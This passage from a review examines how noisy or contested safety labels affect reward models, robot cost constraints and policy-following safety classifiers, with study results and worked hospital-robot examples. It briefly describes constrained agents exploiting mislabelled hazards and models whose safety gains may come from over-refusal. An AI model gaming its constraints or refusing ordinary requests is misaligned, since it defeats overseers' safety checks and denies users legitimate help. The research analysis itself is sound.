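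The researchers compared CleanRM with reward models trained with no correction and with 20 other methods for noisy labels, eight of which also used the trusted set. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the reward model explained 65% of the variation in the test labels with no correction, 77% with TrainRef (the best of the 20 other methods), and 80% with CleanRM. A version of CleanRM with one flip rate for all replies reached only 69%.

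The researchers then used some of these reward models to train two language models, each with about eight billion parameters. The table gives the share of replies to adversarial prompts that an automatic judge called safe:

| Language model and correction | HarmBench | FFT | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, none | 66.5% | 28.7% | 59.5% |
| Qwen3, TrainRef | 74.9% | 44.3% | 67.8% |
| Qwen3, CleanRM | 79.4% | 51.5% | 75.0% |
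| Llama 3.1, none | 52.2% | 39.9% | 46.3% |
| Llama 3.1, TrainRef | 66.7% | 55.9% | 54.0% |
| Llama 3.1, CleanRM | 69.6% | 58.2% | 57.5% |

*CleanRM* reports a relative gain of 79.5% over uncorrected training on FFT, a test of toxic output. The share of replies judged safe rose from 28.7% to 51.5%, so almost half were still judged unsafe.

The results are good evidence that correcting the reward model can make the final language model safer, because the improvement appears on every test and for both models. They are weaker evidence that the method works on human errors. The injected noise was designed to vary from reply to reply, which favours a method built for such noise. It also depended on a model's scores, which another model may find easier to learn than what a human rater tends to miss. The "clean" labels are just the dataset's original ones, and the small check that accompanied the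 audit of eleven datasets found that about 8% of the SafeRLHF labels were wrong.

The judge was told to count any refusal as safe, and the researchers didn't measure over-refusal, so some of the gain could come from models that refuse more requests of every kind. They also didn't train a language model on the uncorrupted labels, so the results don't show how much of the damage the correction undid. Training lasted only 20 updates, so the language models had little time to find gaps in the reward model.

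When hazards are rare, the trusted set would have to be large, and therefore expensive. If 0.1% of cases are unsafe, a trusted set of 1,500 cases contains one or two hazards on average, which is far too few to learn what kinds people tend to miss.

### Pessimistic cost estimates

A developer can penalize the agent for the worst level of danger that the evidence allows instead of the most likely one. One way is to train several models to predict danger, each on a different sample of the labels, and use the highest prediction.

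Suppose each of five cost models misses 10% of hazards and raises a false alarm on 1% of safe states, all independently. Using the highest of the five scores would miss only one hazard in 100,000, but it would mark 4.9% of safe states as unsafe. A safe route of 100 steps would have a 37% chance of no false alarms with one model and a 0.7% chance with five. A robot banned from any state that the highest score marks as unsafe would be unable to leave its dock unless it had a great many routes to choose from.

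This trade-off may also explain part of the reward that simulated robots lost in the earlier test of label noise.

However, five models trained on the same labels won't be independent, so using the highest score protects much better against missing labels than against consistently wrong ones. Where labels are missing, the models' scores will often differ, and the highest one adds useful caution. But if nearly all glass doors are wrongly labeled "safe", all five models will classify glass doors as safe with high confidence.

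For random misses, tightening an average limit is simpler and gives up less reward. The hospital robot is allowed an average of 0.1 stair crossings per trip, and its best policy under that limit earns 8.2 points. If designers fear that labels could miss up to 30% of crossings, they can lower the limit on measured crossings to 0.07, which keeps the true average within 0.1 even if the labels miss the full 30%. If the labels are perfect, the robot earns 8.14 points, a loss of less than 1%. A tighter limit doesn't help with a stair cell that the map always marks as safe, because crossing it adds nothing to the measured average.

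### Relabelling where the agent goes

Wrong labels do the most damage when a constrained agent can exploit them. A random recheck of "safe" labels turns up few hazards, and the agent may never visit most of those. Developers could instead train the agent in a simulator, randomly sample the steps it takes, and ask people to relabel the states at those steps.

The more often an agent exploits a mislabelled hazard, the easier it is to find the error by checking the agent's steps. Suppose the agent spends 10% of its steps in one hazardous state that is labelled safe. People need to check only 44 randomly chosen steps to have a 99% chance of seeing that state, because 0.9⁴⁴ is just under 1%. To have the same chance by checking "safe" labels at random, they would have to check 99% of them.

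After each correction, the developers must retrain the agent and check it again, because it may move to the next gap. Fixing ten gaps at one round each would take about 440 labels and ten rounds of training. When the Road Runner researchers corrected their labels, they went back to the Blocker's original training frames instead of the corner where the agent had learned to wait.

No study seems to have directly compared relabelling an agent's own path with relabelling a random sample. The survey of detectors supports targeted relabelling in general, but it chose items by how suspicious they looked and involved no agents. The earlier comparison between recorded runs and labels on the agent's own behaviour also supports targeting.

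People who check the labels will repeat the original labellers' mistakes if they have the same blind spot, so they need better information than the original labellers had. Hazards that the agent seldom enters are also hard to find. If the agent enters a hazard once in 100,000 steps, it takes about 300,000 checks to have a 95% chance of finding it. Such rare entries barely affect a limit on the average, but even one breaks a ban, and a single entry at the top of a staircase may be enough to cause a fall.

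The agent's path contains few false-unsafe labels, because the agent avoids states labeled unsafe. Developers can find these labels by rechecking the actions that a filter blocked. They can also train a second agent in the simulator without the constraint and check the labels of the states that only this agent visits. The second agent goes wherever the reward is highest, so its path leads to the false-unsafe labels that reduce the first agent's reward the most.

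### Which repair suits which error?

| Kind of error | Suitable repair | What it leaves or costs |
|---|---|---|
| Random slips | Several independent labels, or a corrected loss if the flip rates are known | Many extra labels, or more training data |
| Some raters much less accurate than others | Dawid–Skene | Mistakes that raters share |
| Wrong labels on cases that clearly resemble the other class | A detector, followed by a human check | Hazards that look safe |
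| Error rates that vary from case to case | A method like CleanRM's, with a trusted sample | Hazards too rare to appear in the sample |
| Missing labels in unfamiliar states | Pessimistic costs | Lost usefulness, and confident mistakes |
| False-safe labels that the agent exploits | Better-informed relabelling along its path | Hazards that it seldom enters |
| False-unsafe labels that the agent avoids | Rechecks of blocked actions | Actions that the agent never proposes |

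None of these repairs suits a disputed label. Majority voting and Dawid–Skene will produce a label for the ward corridor, but the nurses will still disagree about it.

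## How should a constraint treat cases on which people disagree?

No correction can settle a contested label, so someone has to choose a rule for combining several judgements into one constraint. The common rules can give different results for the same ratings.

### Six rules for the same ratings

Suppose seven hospital staff and three patients, none of them mistaken about the facts, rate three things the robot might do.

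| Proposed behaviour | Staff who object | Patients who object | All who object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the corridor where patients practise walking | 1 of 7 | 3 of 3 | 4 of 10 |
| Share a narrow service lift with staff | 6 of 7 | 0 of 3 | 6 of 10 |
| Enter a ward at night | 2 of 7 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 10 |

The next table applies six rules to these ratings. Some rules limit average cost, and here that limit is 0.04 per trip. For these rules, the table shows how many times in 100 trips the robot could take each action if nobody objected to its other trips.

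| Rule | Corridor | Lift | Night ward | Who pays for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Allowed | Banned | Allowed | Patients in the corridor |
| Veto by either group | Banned | Banned | Allowed | Anyone waiting for medicine |
| Ban if at least 30% object | Banned | Banned | Banned | Anyone waiting for medicine, even more |
| Share of objections as a cost | 10 times | 6 times | 13 times | Mostly patients in the corridor |
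| Separate cost limit for each group | 4 times | 4 times | 12 times | Both groups, but less often |
| Panel of six staff and six patients | Banned | Allowed | Allowed | Staff in the lift |

### Majorities and vetoes

A majority vote leaves the corridor open although every patient objects. The result depends on who happened to be in the pool of raters. If half the raters had been patients and each group had objected at the same rate as before, 57% would have objected to the corridor and 43% to the lift, which would have reversed both verdicts.

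The best defence of majority voting is that it counts everyone equally and is easy to explain. The hospital doesn't have to decide which groups matter, or ask raters about their age or health. Majority voting works well when the people who bear a risk also get the benefit. It works less well in the corridor, where patients might fall so that staff can save time.

With a group veto, the robot must avoid anything that more than half of either group rejects. This protects patients in the corridor and staff in the lift, but adding groups can rule out many more cases. If five groups each reject 10% of cases independently, all five accept only 0.9⁵, or 59%, of cases, and the robot must avoid the other 41%. It would have to avoid only 10% if all five groups rejected the same cases.

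Vetoes also magnify labelling mistakes. Suppose each of the five groups has three raters, and each rater independently objects to 10% of harmless cases. A majority of a group's raters will then object to 2.8% of harmless cases, and at least one of the five groups will veto 13% of them. A veto is therefore easiest to defend when the harm is irreversible and falls mainly on the group that holds the veto.

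### Thresholds and graded costs

A threshold on the share of raters who object doesn't require dividing raters into groups, but whether it protects a minority depends on the minority's share of the raters. If three of ten raters are patients, they can reach a 30% threshold on their own only if all three object. If only one rater in ten were a patient, the patients could not reach it unless some staff objected too.

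Small pools also make the share imprecise. If 20% of everyone in the hospital would object to something, a random sample of ten people has a 32% chance of containing three or more objectors.

Some commercial filters already let customers adjust a threshold. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) describes a filter that accepts a list of unsafe categories and a sensitivity setting between 0 and 1 with every request. But the setting applies to the model's confidence that content is unsafe. That confidence matches the share of people who object only if the model has learned to predict that share.

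Developers can avoid a cut-off by using the share of people who object to an action as its penalty. The penalty is then 0.4 for crossing the corridor, 0.6 for using the lift and 0.3 for the night ward. This gives the agent more reason to avoid the lift than the night ward, and a unanimous objection counts for more than a close vote.

The flaw appears when the limit applies to an average. With a limit of 0.04 and 100 trips a day, the robot may cross the corridor ten times. If the hospital adds 100 daily deliveries to an empty storeroom, the robot may cross 20 times. This doubles the risk to patients, because the corridor is no safer and the harmless trips only lower the average.

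The share of people who object also doesn't measure how severe the harm would be. Staff may dislike the lift because it is cramped, while patients fear breaking a hip elsewhere, yet the lift is rated worse because a larger share of people object to it. Weighting objections by severity would correct the ranking, but extra harmless trips would still lower the average.

A separate limit for each group reduces this problem. Each corridor crossing has a cost of 1.0 for the patients, so the same limit of 0.04 allows four crossings in 100 trips instead of ten. Each group needs its own multiplier λ during training. Harmless trips still dilute the average, which a ban on the worst cases or a limit on crossings per day would prevent. A small group can also be outvoted within a larger one, as wheelchair users might be among the patients. Adding more groups protects more people but leaves fewer raters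 in each. With three patients, one changed answer moves the cost by 0.33.

### Choosing a jury

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) proposes that developers state openly whose judgements a classifier should follow. The developer specifies a panel, such as six women and six men, and software predicts how the panel's members would vote on each new case.

They demonstrated the idea on 107,620 social media comments. Five annotators from a pool of 17,280 had rated the toxicity of each comment on a scale of 0 to 4. The dataset also recorded the annotators' gender, race, politics and other characteristics. A neural network learned to predict how each annotator would rate a comment that nobody had rated. It works like a film recommendation system, combining the text of the comment with the annotator's group memberships and past ratings.

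To judge a new comment, the software fills the seats at random with annotators who fit the specification and averages their predicted ratings. It does this 100 times and uses the median result, so a few badly predicted jurors have little influence.

In the hospital corridor case, all six patients on the panel would object, so a majority would object if at least one of the six staff did too. If jurors are drawn from a larger pool with the same rates of objection, 60% of panels have a majority who object and the other 40% are tied. The software can display this split so the hospital can see that the verdict is close.

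The network's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier. For Black annotators, the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. Some improvement was inevitable, because the standard classifier predicts the same rating for everybody. But a version of the network given only each annotator's groups had an error of 0.81, so most of the gain came from learning about individuals. This supports Gordon and colleagues' decision not to assume that members of a group agree.

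They then asked moderators of online communities to design juries, and analysed 16 of them. These juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members as the annotators of an average comment in the dataset, 74% of whom were White. On average, a moderator's jury reversed 13.6% of the standard classifier's decisions. Annotators disagreed more often about the comments with reversed decisions (46.4%) than about the others (37.2%). The experiment shows that the choice of jury matters, but not that the new decisions were better.

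One objection is that whoever chooses the jury can control the verdict. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could leave out a group that the decision affects, or select racist jurors and get a racist classifier. They reply that every dataset already has an implicit jury, which nobody chose deliberately and few people know about. They want organisations to publish the jury's composition so that others can challenge it.

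Gordon and colleagues also warn that a platform could use the jury to avoid responsibility for its decisions. The jurors never see the case or discuss it, and may not know that software is predicting their votes. They therefore recommend regular checks on how well the predictions represent each group.

### Training on the full spread of ratings

Both thresholds and graded costs need a model that predicts how many people would object. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues for training on the full distribution of ratings instead of the majority's answer. If 40% of raters object to a case, training minimises

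loss = −0.4 ln q − 0.6 ln(1 − q)

where q is the predicted share of objectors. The loss is lowest when q is 0.4. With the majority's label, "safe", the loss is −ln(1 − q), which is lowest when q is zero. A filter that blocks anything above 30% would therefore block this case after the first kind of training and allow it after the second.

Developers can keep the same information in ordinary labels by showing the model the case once with each rater's answer. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) compares the two approaches.

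*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) reports discouraging results from three classifiers trained on social media posts, each labelled by three people as hateful, offensive or normal. The first classifier was trained on the majority labels, and the second on the share of annotators who chose each label. The third had a separate output for each of 106 annotators, and these outputs were averaged to get a verdict.

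| Training method | Accuracy where raters agreed | Accuracy where raters disagreed | Average confidence when wrong about "hateful" or "offensive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 80% | 58% | 71% |
| Shares of raters | 80% | 58% | 65% |
| One output per annotator | 83% | 55% | 50% |

Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that changes in training can't recover what the majority vote discards, and that the way people collect the labels has to change instead. They recommend a graded scale of harm and more raters from the communities that the posts target.

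However, accuracy is a poor test of this kind of training. Suppose 60% of all potential raters would call a post hateful and the rest would call it offensive. When three of them split two to one, the majority chooses "hateful" only 60% of the time. Even a model that predicted the true shares exactly would match the majority in only 60% of such cases, close to what these classifiers achieved. The fall in confidence is more relevant, because a developer could send low-confidence cases to a person. But it is weak evidence that the model can identify the cases people dispute, since averaging 106 outputs tends to lower confidence on all cases.

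A language model can predict a person's harm ratings more accurately from examples of that person's own ratings than from average ratings. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people each rate how harmful 150 prompts were, most of them borderline, on a scale from 0 to 100. When GPT-5 was given a person's ratings of 100 prompts, its predictions for the other 50 were off by 19.5 points on average. When it was given average ratings instead, the error was 25.6 points.

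The safety judge WildGuard had an error of 40.3 points when Li and colleagues used its safe-or-unsafe verdicts and 36.4 when they used its probabilities, compared with 38.6 for random guessing. Its developers built WildGuard to sort prompts into two classes, so the task was unfamiliar, but the result shows that a yes-or-no verdict contains little information about borderline cases.

Personal predictions could help set limits for individual users when only the user bears the risk. They can't settle the dispute about the corridor, because a nurse can't accept the risk on a patient's behalf.

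Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, tested how the treatment of disagreement affects a trained language model. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who rated replies on a five-point scale. Raters gave different scores to the same reply in about 85% of cases. The researchers then trained seven language models with DPO on toxicity ratings that they had combined in five ways. GPT-4o-mini scored the new replies from 0 (not toxic) to 1 (highly toxic):

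| How the researchers combined the ratings | Average change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Kept every rating | −0.242 |
| Averaged the ratings | −0.229 |
| Took the majority's rating | −0.158 |
| Used one rater | −0.146 |
| Kept only replies with full agreement | −0.039 |

The amount of data probably explains part of the difference. The 1,761 replies had 5,475 toxicity ratings, so keeping every rating gives about three times as many examples as keeping one per reply, and requiring full agreement leaves only a few hundred. But averaging also leaves one rating per reply, and it did almost as well as keeping every rating, which suggests that a majority vote discards useful information. With about three raters per reply and five possible scores, many replies may have had no majority.

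Lowering average toxicity doesn't necessarily protect the people who objected. GPT-4o-mini applied one definition of toxicity to every reply, and Ali and colleagues didn't measure which groups would still have objected. They found that models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than those trained on men's, so the choice of raters has some effect on behaviour.

### Settling the dispute in a written policy

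The hospital could decide the question before labelling starts instead of combining votes. Its policy might ban the robot from any corridor where patients are practising, unless a nurse walks beside it.

The strongest argument for this approach is that people know in advance what the constraint forbids, whoever does the labelling. A patient who falls can also point to the rule that the hospital broke or failed to write. OpenAI makes a similar argument in *Our approach to the Model Spec* for its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. It calls the document a reference point that people can use to understand, criticise and help improve the company's approach.

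The objection to a written policy is that it only moves the dispute to whoever writes it. Oesterling and colleagues illustrate this with the principle that a model should encourage "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". Any clearer version would have to favour somebody's understanding of those words. A policy can also miss harms that its writers don't notice, as may have happened with stereotypes in the study by Rastogi and colleagues.

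Defenders of a written policy can reply that every other rule in this section also depends on someone's choice of groups, threshold or jury, and that a written policy at least lets outsiders see that choice. This reply is convincing only if the hospital publishes the policy and patients have some way to change it.

### Can a classifier follow a policy it has just read?

Until recently, a new policy required new labels and a new classifier. Some classifiers now take the policy as input along with the text they judge. *PAM* (2025) describes several, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. *SingGuard* (2026) presents another, whose operators can narrow, extend or replace the rules to suit a product or region. Operators can therefore change disputed rules without relabelling data, provided the classifier applies the new rules correctly.

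*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,000 conversations, each paired with three policies of increasing difficulty. The first policy contains about 16 independent rules. The second adds exceptions and conditions, bringing the total to about 29 rules. The third has about 33 rules that use invented concepts, so a model can't rely on prior knowledge about safety. The model had to list exactly the rules that the chatbot had broken, usually five to seven.

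| Model and method | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

The table shows how often each model got the whole list right, so a mistake on one rule counts as a failure. If errors on different rules were independent, GPT-5.5's scores would mean it made mistakes on about 4% of individual rules in the first two columns and 6% in the third. A filter that only has to decide whether a reply breaks any rule could make fewer mistakes than the table suggests. *Jev-Guard* (2026) reports 93.7% accuracy on safety verdicts for a model that first picks the relevant policy from a tree and then applies it, although it was tested on different cases.

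The drop for gpt-oss-safeguard matters more for contested cases because people often settle them with exceptions. The hospital's compromise, for example, depends on the words "unless a nurse walks beside it". Zhang and colleagues found that models often applied an exception because one phrase seemed to match, while missing details that ruled it out. A filter making this mistake might allow the crossing because a nurse is somewhere in the corridor. The specialised model did much better when it checked one rule at a time with the relevant context already selected, but this takes many more runs.

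Human reviewers removed conversations and rules from the benchmark if they found them ambiguous. The scores therefore measure how well models apply rules when the answer is clear, not what they would do when the policy doesn't cover a case or when careful readers would interpret it differently.

### Asking the public about the rules

Developers can also ask the public what the policy should contain. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible replies to each of several prompts on which opinions might differ. A language model ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time and disagreed with them most on political, sexual and graphic content and on criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

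Researchers and a language model turned these gaps into proposed changes. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. The reviewers considered risks that participants hadn't been asked to weigh, such as large-scale political manipulation. For that reason, it is reasonable not to treat the rankings as a binding vote, but doing so leaves the final decision with the company.

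OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model behind the 80% figure had earlier training on human preferences, which may have influenced how it interpreted the Spec. The figure is also an average, so a minority of people may have disagreed with the rankings much more often than the rest. For example, the average would be 80% if 80% of people agreed with the rankings 90% of the time and the other 20% agreed only 40% of the time.

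OpenAI looked for preferences that participants shared and left disagreement among them for future research. The process can therefore correct a policy that most people dislike, but it doesn't yet address cases like the corridor, where the public is divided. OpenAI also didn't ask participants whether they approved of the final proposals.

A hospital could also keep each group's ratings after writing the policy. If most patients still object to something the policy allows, the hospital can ask them why, then either change the rule or publish its reasons for keeping it.
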